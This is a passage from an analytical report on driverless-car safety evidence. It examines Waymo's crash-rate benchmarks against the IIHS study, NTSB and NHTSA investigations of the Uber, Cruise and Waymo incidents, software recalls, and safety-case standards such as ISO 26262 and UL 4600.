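Simulators for some robots have produced evidence of the fifth kind. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared controllers on four object-handling tasks and found that simulated scores correlated strongly with real ones but were slightly too high. Such a simulator can help a developer choose the better of two controllers, but it cannot show that a failure rate is below a fixed limit unless someone has measured the bias. Researchers can measure the bias with some real trials when the failure is common, such as a robot dropping things, but for fatal crashes the same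 check would take hundreds of millions of real miles.

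## Crash records of driverless fleets

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in five areas: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million around San Francisco, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company compares its crashes in these areas with those of human drivers on the same kinds of street.

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
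|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The table counts every crash, whoever was at fault. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes and about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020 and 58. A count as small as 3 can vary a lot by chance, so the true reduction in serious crashes could be anywhere between 85% and 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right.

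The reduction varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections against an expected 404, and 7 crashes in which it injured or made contact with a pedestrian against an expected 93. Rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below the expected number (88 against 169), and they now make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes. A car can avoid most intersection crashes by never running a red light, but it has much less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

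### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file under the Standing General Order, a 2021 NHTSA order that requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. It takes human crashes from state databases of police reports and human mileage from state traffic estimates, using only data from the counties where it operates and excluding freeways.

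The benchmark counts each vehicle involved in a crash, rather than each crash. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet's crashes are counted the way an individual driver's are, so comparing its record with the number of crashes per mile would make the fleet look about twice as dangerous as it is.

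Waymo then adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive. Suppose a city has six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If residents drive a quarter of their miles downtown, the citywide rate is three. A taxi fleet that drives half of its miles downtown should be compared with a benchmark of four. Waymo does this calculation with map cells of about half a square mile. In the notes to its data, Waymo (2025) reports that the adjustment raised the benchmark by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes, based on driving through July 2024.

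The last step accounts for human crashes that are not reported to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The estimate is national and may not fit each city, and Waymo cannot put a margin of error on it. Waymo does not correct the figures for serious crashes or airbag deployments in this way, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

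These choices affect the size of the reduction in injury crashes but don't account for all of it. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Removing the location adjustment as well would leave about 66%, if its effect is still 29%.

### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, used a more laborious method that avoided the correction for unreported crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with the 1,692 records that all companies had filed under the federal order from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. The researchers then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or involved no real crash, such as when a parking-gate arm came down on a car,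 which left 736.

They judged from each report whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents (22%). The judgement is subjective, but it agrees fairly well with actual police involvement, which occurred in 68% of the "yes" cases and 16% of the "no" cases.

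Only Waymo had published its mileage, so the crash rate is calculated from the 64 of these incidents that involved its driverless cars, over about 50 million miles. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. This is a reduction of 68%, with a statistical uncertainty range of 60% to 75%.

| Area | Waymo incidents | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
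|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a 4% increase for Austin, and the 3% in the study itself differs only because of rounding. Neither figure is strong evidence, because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there and one fewer incident would have turned the increase into a 48% reduction. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

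The study's result for cyclists is just as uncertain. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 19% above that of human drivers, but this estimate is based on three incidents and is compatible with anything from a 62% reduction to almost four times the human rate. Waymo's larger dataset shows 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists.

### Why San Francisco looks so different

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues report 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there. Part of the gap arises because the two figures count different types of crashes. For injury crashes alone, the San Francisco reduction in the IIHS data is 76%, though this figure is based on five crashes.

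The 35% is probably too low, because the area's police records seem to omit many minor human crashes. According to Waymo's notes, California's records systematically under-report crashes that cause only damage. The IIHS data also suggest under-reporting, since injury crashes make up 53% of the human crashes recorded around San Francisco, against 44% in Los Angeles and 41% in Austin, where the damage threshold for reporting is the same. These omissions lower the human crash rate but not Waymo's, because the researchers counted Waymo's minor crashes from the company's own reports.

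The official estimate of human mileage around San Francisco rose by 29% in 2024, which Teoh and colleagues suspect may be an error. The increase lowered the human crash rate by a quarter. Measured against the 2023 human rate, Waymo's 2024 crash rate would be 48% lower instead of 31% lower.

Geography explains most of the remaining difference. The table applies Waymo's correction for unreported crashes to the human injury-crash rates in the IIHS data and compares the result with Waymo's benchmark.

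| Area | IIHS human rate, per million miles | With the correction | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.57 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.11 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 1.88 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction accounts for the whole difference between the two human rates. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times the IIHS rate. The IIHS rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the streets its cars used, which were mostly in the dense city itself.

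Waymo's approach is better in principle, because taxis in central San Francisco should be compared with human drivers there, not in the suburbs. But it depends on traffic estimates for very small areas, and a benchmark of 6.71 should be treated with some suspicion. The main conclusion doesn't depend on that figure. If the true figure were half as high, Waymo's cars would still have 80% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, and against the corrected figure for the whole region they would have 64% fewer.

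### Deaths and the 275 million miles

Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so in early July 2026 it must have passed the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock had thought too many for test driving. Its fleet is far larger than the hundred cars in their RAND example, and it drove about 80% of the miles after 2024.

The distance alone does not show that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, because the RAND test also requires that nobody die. Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars through August 2026. Reyes is an injury lawyer with an interest in such cases, but the list draws on federal reports and police accounts:

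- a collision between several vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025
- a crash in Tempe, near Phoenix, in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a turning Waymo and another vehicle then struck him
- a crash in Dallas in August 2026, in which, as Ardary (2026), in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*, also reports, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo.

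Nobody has established that a Waymo car caused any of these deaths. But the human death rate includes crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong, so a fair comparison must also count every fatal crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever caused it.

The IIHS data allow a rough comparison. Human drivers in the four IIHS areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would result in about six fatal crashes. Waymo had two, not counting Dallas, which is not among the five areas. A third of the human rate is encouraging, but a fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer such crashes about 6% of the time. The data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 96% below the human rate to 21% above it.

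By the RAND method, two deaths raise the required distance to 578 million miles. This standard is harsh for Waymo because the RAND benchmark counts each death once, while the fleet's total includes any fatal crash involving one of its cars. Waymo says it has not driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it does not publish a separate comparison for them.

Serious crashes have fallen by 95%, but deaths may have fallen by less. If fatal crashes had also fallen by 95%, we would expect 0.3 of them instead of six, and the chance of seeing two or more would be only about 4%. By Waymo's definition, both fatal crashes should be among its three or so serious ones, whereas for human drivers only about one serious crash in ten is fatal. A carefully driven car can avoid causing a crash but may not be able to avoid a speeding driver, and the deadliest crashes may more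 often involve one. Two fatal crashes are too few to establish whether deaths have fallen by less than serious crashes.

### What the record leaves out

The 271.3 million miles combine many versions of the software, so a recent version could be worse than the average. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, and that researchers routinely pool different versions when they study safety features such as automatic braking. Its published totals also show no sign of a decline in safety. Subtracting the figures in Waymo's *From the road* (2026), which run to the end of March, from the June figures leaves roughly 30 injury crashes for the second quarter of 2026, where human drivers would have had about 160, and no additional serious crashes.

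This check works well for common harms but badly for rare ones. A new version that drives 8 million miles in its first two weeks should have about five injury crashes, so a doubling might be noticeable. But Waymo has had about one serious crash per 90 million miles, and a new version with ten times that rate would probably still have no more than one in two weeks.

The comparison also provides little evidence about freeways, where IIHS found that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes occurred. Waymo excludes freeways because it has driven few miles on them. The five areas also get little or no snow. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were on the road in Denver by August 2026, but the data don't include that city. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company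 has mapped in advance. Waymo responds to such objections that the human benchmark covers the same places and so the same weather. That makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show that the result would hold on freeways or in snow.

Time of day may bias the comparison in the other direction. Crash rates are higher late at night, and Waymo can't adjust for this because the human mileage data are annual averages. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If the taxis' crashes skew this way because they do more of their driving at night, the benchmark understates how often human drivers would crash with the same share of night driving.

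Driverless cars also often have nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars counted in the IIHS crash rate, 31 were empty. Waymo points out that its figures include injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes that deployed airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did, so empty cars can explain only a small part of the difference.

Teoh and colleagues raise the further problem that empty trips add traffic. Waymo answers that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased, but this understates the rise needed. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced to cause as many injury crashes.

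Crash rates leave out some kinds of harm. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reports that a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion. Nobody crashed, so the incident has no effect on the crash rate. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that stopped in a freeway lane in October 2025. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo says that its data account for the danger of stopping unexpectedly, but it counts only crashes in which something touches its car. This rule is reasonable because police records also leave out human drivers whose cars nobody touched, but it excludes a kind of harm that overcautious automated cars may cause more often than people do.

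### A company that analyses itself

Waymo chose the outcomes, designed the benchmark and published the results, and it has an obvious interest in favorable ones. Its main reply is that others can check the work. The crash reports are federal records, and the company publishes its mileage for each map cell and the category it assigned to each crash. Researchers have reviewed the underlying methods for scientific journals. In October 2024, after comments from outside readers, Waymo began counting crashes with injuries of unknown severity, which raised its own total. The same release also raised the human benchmark by introducing the location adjustment.

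Waymo's count of serious crashes shows why outside checks are useful. The company includes a crash only if it has a police report describing an incapacitating injury or a death. Its own reports to NHTSA suggest a higher number. Teoh and colleagues found two driverless crashes through 2024 with injuries that Waymo had labelled serious, and Reyes found four more between June 2025 and July 2026. Adding the two fatal crashes gives eight, which is 86% below the expected 58, rather than the headline 95%. Some of Reyes's four may have happened in other cities or with a human driver on board, and the tally omits any non-fatal serious crashes from early 2025. The reduction is still large, but its size depends on how a few crashes are classified.

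Independent reviews mostly support Waymo's analysis. The IIHS study used different methods and a less favourable benchmark, and still found a reduction of about two thirds. Understanding AI reviewed the reports of 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that involved an injury or an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and another road user hit it from some other direction in 24 more. Only one crash involved a moving Waymo hitting someone in circumstances where it could plausibly share the blame. Most of the Waymos' other apparent mistakes were stops in the wrong place. However, these reviews rely on Waymo's own descriptions of events, so they are not independent of its data.

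Insurance claims provide separate evidence. A study of 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared only with drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference. But Waymo wrote the study with the insurer Swiss Re, as NBC Bay Area notes.

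None of these comparisons uses a competent and careful driver as the benchmark. Waymo says it cannot build such a benchmark because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. If such drivers crash half as often as the average driver, as in the invented city described earlier, Waymo's cars would still have about 64% fewer injury crashes than those drivers.

### Other operators

The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate a crash rate. Reyes counts 1,434 automated-driving crashes in the federal file from June 2025 through July 2026, of which 1,200 involved Waymo. Without mileage, a reader can't tell whether Waymo's cars crash more often than other companies' or drive much more. IIHS says Waymo is the only company to provide its driverless mileage.

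| Operator | Driverless mileage | Crash information |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Published by city and updated regularly | Federal reports, plus dates and locations |
| Tesla | None that allows a crash rate | Federal reports with the descriptions redacted |
| Zoox, May Mobility | None that allows a crash rate | Federal reports with descriptions |
| Apollo Go (China) | A total announced by the company | No public government data |

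Tesla, which runs taxis in Austin, reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026. Understanding AI could say little more because Tesla redacts almost everything important from its reports, including what happened. Over the same seven months, Zoox reported five injury crashes and May Mobility two, some with safety drivers on board. These counts have to be judged against miles driven, since zero crashes would be excellent over 50 million miles but unremarkable over 100,000.

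The largest gap in the crash records is in China. Apollo Go, Baidu's taxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, more than twice the distance in the IIHS study. The Chinese government publishes no crash data, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove posts from the public about automated cars crashing or having problems. One large failure still became public in April 2026, when Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed.

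Even the American data are becoming harder to use in some ways. Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report most crashes that cause no injury and less than $1,000 of damage, unless their car hit something or no other vehicle was involved. This brings the federal threshold closer to the one for police reports, which Teoh and colleagues welcome. But the federal data now include a larger share of the minor crashes that automated cars cause than of those in which another vehicle hits them. Waymo has stopped comparing its minor crashes with those of human drivers because no human data have the same bias.

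Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage for each location, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately. They also ask for one clearly marked record per crash, the injury scale that police use, and limits on redaction. Their method required three people to read hundreds of reports, and they call it unsustainable as fleets grow. With these changes, a researcher could calculate any company's crash rate on the day the data came out.

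## Investigations, recalls and suspensions

Investigators work out how a particular failure happened, even if nobody was hurt, whereas a crash rate measures how often a fleet crashes. In the United States, NHTSA investigates possible defects and can order a recall, and a state can restrict a company's permit to operate. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines causes and recommends changes. It has no enforcement powers (Education Week, 2026).

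### Uber's test car in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The main argument for allowing such tests was that a human operator behind the wheel could take over. Arizona did not review a company's safety plans before testing began.

The NTSB found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a marked crossing. When the software recognised the emergency, it waited a second before acting, a delay that Uber had added to reduce false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted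 automatic braking. The operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor.

Uber stopped testing for nine months. Before resuming, it removed the delay, changed the software to keep each object's history, turned the factory braking back on and put a second employee in each car.

### Cruise in San Francisco

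On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres.

Cruise had state permits, and two months earlier California had approved paid driverless rides throughout the city at all hours. The company had also published a study of its first million driverless miles, which found that its cars had fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers.

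Investigators found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to clear the lane after side impacts. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes, but the software could do so without first locating the pedestrian.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at their first meeting, and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly for misrepresenting safety information. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play the full video for officials over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out, and the company later paid federal penalties.

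Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. The omission in the first federal report also matters for crash statistics, because a researcher using that report would have counted one injury crash started by a human driver and had no reason to suspect a dangerous fault in the taxi.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses, then drove past them while their red lights were still flashing. School officials documented six violations in Atlanta and 19 in Austin, including one while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The crash rates don't include these violations because none caused a collision.

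Those rates were the best evidence for letting the fleet operate, and by July 2025 it had driven 100 million miles. In October, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), based on a single media report. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, officials thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour. The feature could then treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make it drive on, which it had not done before. All 3,067 recalled cars had the fault.

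Waymo updated its whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. A week later, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations asked in an email whether the company had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as Austin's schools had requested, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo filed one in December but declined to suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

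The incidents continued, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The November fix stopped the car from overriding a correct decision to wait, but it could not prevent a human from giving the wrong answer. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another case on 25 March.

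In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. The fix was not enough to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses, but it may still have reduced how often they did so. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, whereas the fleet then drove with the fix for most of a school year and roughly doubled its weekly mileage. Most incidents would probably have come after the fix even if it had halved the rate.

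### A child in a school zone

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the collision from video. The girl got out of a car queuing at a stop sign and ran into the road between that car and the SUV in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25, about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked before hitting her.

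Waymo's safety evidence included its crash record and scenario tests against the attentive-driver model. The scenario tests measure how the car responds to a sudden danger. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car was cautious enough in the seconds before the danger appeared, given that it was on a street with children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars at drop-off time.

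With the half-second response and hard braking assumed for the taxi in earlier examples, a car needs 7.9 metres to stop from 17 mph but only 3.7 metres from 10 mph. A fast response may therefore not make up for approaching too quickly, and a speed within the limit may still be unsafe. The NTSB's preliminary report does not give a probable cause, and neither agency's document announces a change to the software.

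### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

An operational design domain can include a dangerous condition because nobody thought to exclude it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected the water, slowed down and kept going. Waymo's cars were allowed to operate there even though they had no reliable response to deep water at that speed. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that it narrowed the domain the same day, using weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood.

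Closed freeway lanes were harder for Waymo's cars to handle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 13 cases in April and May. Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp, and seven around San Francisco drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Some cars did not recognise the construction zone, or gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo's main published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it provided no direct evidence about this problem.

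Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated its software to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes the two events that California cited. Three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

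California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Although nobody had been hurt, it called their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. To return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

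On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no fix when it announced that recall, so its cars are to stay off freeways in the interim. The other concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for the second recall on 6 November.

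### Counting failures and comparing them with people

Case reports cannot show how common a failure is. Waymo's cars were recorded entering freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May, and had 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November. Without the number of freeway miles or closures in each period, nobody can tell from these counts whether the summer update reduced the rate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) says that NHTSA's total for school buses is hidden from the public. It also reports Waymo's statement that its cars have received no citations since March, but a citation requires somebody to notice the violation and report it.

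A case also cannot show whether human drivers would have done better. In the January incident in Austin, six vehicles passed the bus. Five had human drivers, and the sixth was a Waymo, which had been the first to stop. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that Austin's schools recorded thousands of violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers.

Those totals don't show whether Waymo's cars commit violations at a higher rate than human drivers either, because the rates depend on how often each group meets a stopped bus. Suppose human drivers committed 5,000 violations in the period in which Waymo's cars committed 19. Waymo's rate would be almost four times the human rate if its cars made up one in 1,000 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, but less than half the human rate if they made up one in 100. Waymo's safety board looked at human violation rates before deciding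 on the recall, but the company's report to NHTSA does not include those rates.

An investigator can still judge a failure without these rates, because driving past a stopped school bus is illegal and dangerous no matter how many people do it.

### How a software recall works

A recall normally asks owners to bring their cars to a dealer, and many never do. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can update it remotely, so the word means something different here. The process has roughly five steps:

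1. The company learns of a failure from its own monitoring, a citation, a video or a regulator.
2. An internal committee decides whether to restrict the cars while engineers look for the cause.
3. Engineers write and test a fix, then install it on a few cars at a time.
4. A more senior board decides whether the problem calls for a recall.
5. The company files a report with NHTSA describing the defect, the vehicles affected and the remedy.

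The report can come well after the fix.

| Waymo recall | Vehicles | Remedy | Report filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | 1,212 | Complete on 26 December 2024 | 12 May 2025 |
| School buses | 3,067 | Complete on 17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | Temporary restrictions from 20 April 2026 | 6 May 2026 |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Complete on 29 June 2026 | June 2026 |
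| Police directing traffic | 4,488 | Complete on 6 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving; no fix yet | 19 November 2026 |

The first row comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo had fixed the last car more than four months before it filed, and said it was conducting the recall to meet its reporting obligations. A recall filed after the fix is useful mainly as evidence, because it puts the fault and the company's explanation on the public record. The flooding and freeway recalls, by contrast, document restrictions that were still protecting people when Waymo filed. NHTSA told Waymo to add a description of the final remedy to the flooding report.

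A remote update can remove a fault from thousands of cars within days, but it can also introduce one to all of them, as the school-bus case shows. Waymo's release of 20 August did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September, and the weeks of limited use before then did not reveal the problem. The first incident the company knows of happened on 22 September.

That is unsurprising for a rare fault. Waymo linked this one to 12 citations over roughly 18 million miles of driving. A week-long trial on a tenth of the fleet would have covered about 200,000 miles, with a one-in-eight chance of producing at least one citation. Close monitoring can catch incidents that don't lead to citations, but only if engineers know what to look for.

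Engineers therefore also have to test a fix in situations where it might do harm. The school-bus fix makes a car less likely to move out of the way, so they should check that the car still makes room for an ambulance. If a fix gives construction zones priority over other hazards, they should test it with a lorry swerving towards the car beside a line of cones. Replays and scenario catalogues work well for these tests, but they miss interactions that nobody thought to include.

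Waymo does most of the checking of its updates itself. In its school-bus filing, it mentions "successful validation" without describing the tests or their results, and NHTSA does not approve an update before a company installs it. Outsiders can look for new faults in later crash reports, citations and videos, and NHTSA can open an inquiry if a remedy seems inadequate. In the school-bus case, NHTSA opened one almost a year after the last car received the fix.

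## Safety cases and technical standards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. It is supposed to supply the kind of detail missing from Waymo's school-bus filing. British offshore oil operators have had to write safety cases since the 1990s, following an inquiry into the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. Some driverless-car companies now write them too.

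### A fragment for pedestrian detection

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector misses no more than one pedestrian in 10,000". Evidence is something an assessor can inspect, such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting a broad claim into narrower ones that engineers can test. Writers also record their assumptions and the context, such as the operational design domain. Many draw the safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

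Suppose, in an invented example, that the taxi's developers reserve a tenth of its limit of 0.5 serious crashes per million miles for pedestrians whom the taxi fails to detect. Their main claim is that such failures cause no more than 0.05 serious crashes per million miles. The taxi finds a pedestrian in its path once every 20 miles, or 50,000 times per million miles. The argument splits the main claim in two:

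- The detector misses no more than one in 10,000 of these pedestrians.
- A separate lidar monitor brakes in time for at least 99% of the pedestrians the detector misses.

If both are true, and every pedestrian missed by both systems counts as a serious crash, the rate is at most

50,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 0.05 per million miles

The developers have three pieces of evidence, none of which includes a failure.

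| Evidence | What it supports, with 95% confidence | Where the support ends |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 recorded encounters | The detector misses no more than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians like those recorded | Only 300 recordings show children, so the miss rate for children could be as high as 1% |
| 300 track runs with the detector switched off | The monitor brakes for at least 99% of pedestrians on the track | Whatever makes the detector miss a real pedestrian, such as heavy spray, may also blind the lidar |
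| 20 million driverless miles | Fewer than 0.15 crashes per million miles | This is three times the limit, and it applies to the software and conditions of those miles |

The field data partly make up for the weakness of the track runs. If the detector missed as many pedestrians as its claim allows, and heavy spray made the monitor fail in one of every five of those misses, there would be one crash per million miles. The fleet would then have had about 20 crashes, so the field data rule this out. But they can't distinguish a rate of 0.15 crashes per million miles from 0.05, which would take 60 million miles without a crash. The last threefold reduction, from 0.15 to 0.05, therefore depends on assuming that the monitor works as well when the detector really misses someone as it did when engineers switched the detector off. Writing this assumption down lets an assessor challenge it.

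Each of the two component tests would pass an inadequate component up to 5% of the time, so the developers can claim 95% confidence in each narrower claim but only 90% confidence that both hold.

### What the standards cover

No single standard covers everything a safety case for the taxi needs.

| Standard | Status | Subject | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Hazards from faults in a car's electronics and software | Hazards from a detector that works as designed but isn't good enough |
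| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Hazards that arise without a fault | How many unknown weaknesses may remain |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | AI components in road vehicles | Which test scores are good enough for a given component |
| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Design and checking of a whole automated driving system | How much risk is acceptable |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Safety cases for vehicles that operate without human supervision | The format of the case and the acceptable level of risk |
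| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | 2024; successor in preparation | AI and safety functions in any industry | Everything, in a formal sense, since it is only guidance |

ISO 26262 is hard to apply to a trained detector because it relies on explicit specifications. ISO 21448 works with "triggering conditions", which are circumstances that expose a weakness in a system. Low sun might be one for the taxi's camera. Engineers test the system under the triggering conditions they know about and search for others. If the risk is too high, they change the design or restrict where the vehicle may go. They must then argue that the remaining unknown conditions are sufficiently unlikely to cause harm. Burton and McDermid object that this process doesn't make a vehicle resilient to conditions nobody foresaw, and they expect some unforeseen conditions to remain in any system this complex.

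ISO/PAS 8800 builds on the same approach. An ISO draft includes sections on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems and on fitting work on an AI component into the safety work for the whole vehicle. ISO/TS 5083 covers that wider work, from designing an automated driving system to verifying and validating it.

UL 4600 differs from the others in making the safety case itself the main requirement. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), gave developers long lists of prompts to make them less likely to overlook a hazard. The third edition added self-driving lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). A company can present its safety case as text, a table or a diagram. Conformity shows that a company has dealt with the required topics, but because each company sets its own acceptance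 criteria, two that conform may have accepted quite different levels of risk.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes three uses of AI. In the taxi, these could be a trained detector that triggers emergency braking, a hand-written monitor that guards a trained planner, and an AI tool that helps engineers write the monitor. The certification company Nemko notes that the report gives advice, not requirements. TR 5469's successor, TS 22440, will include requirements for developers to use with existing safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. TS 22440 was still in preparation in April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed comments on a draft of the part that gives examples.

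### AMLAS, stage by stage

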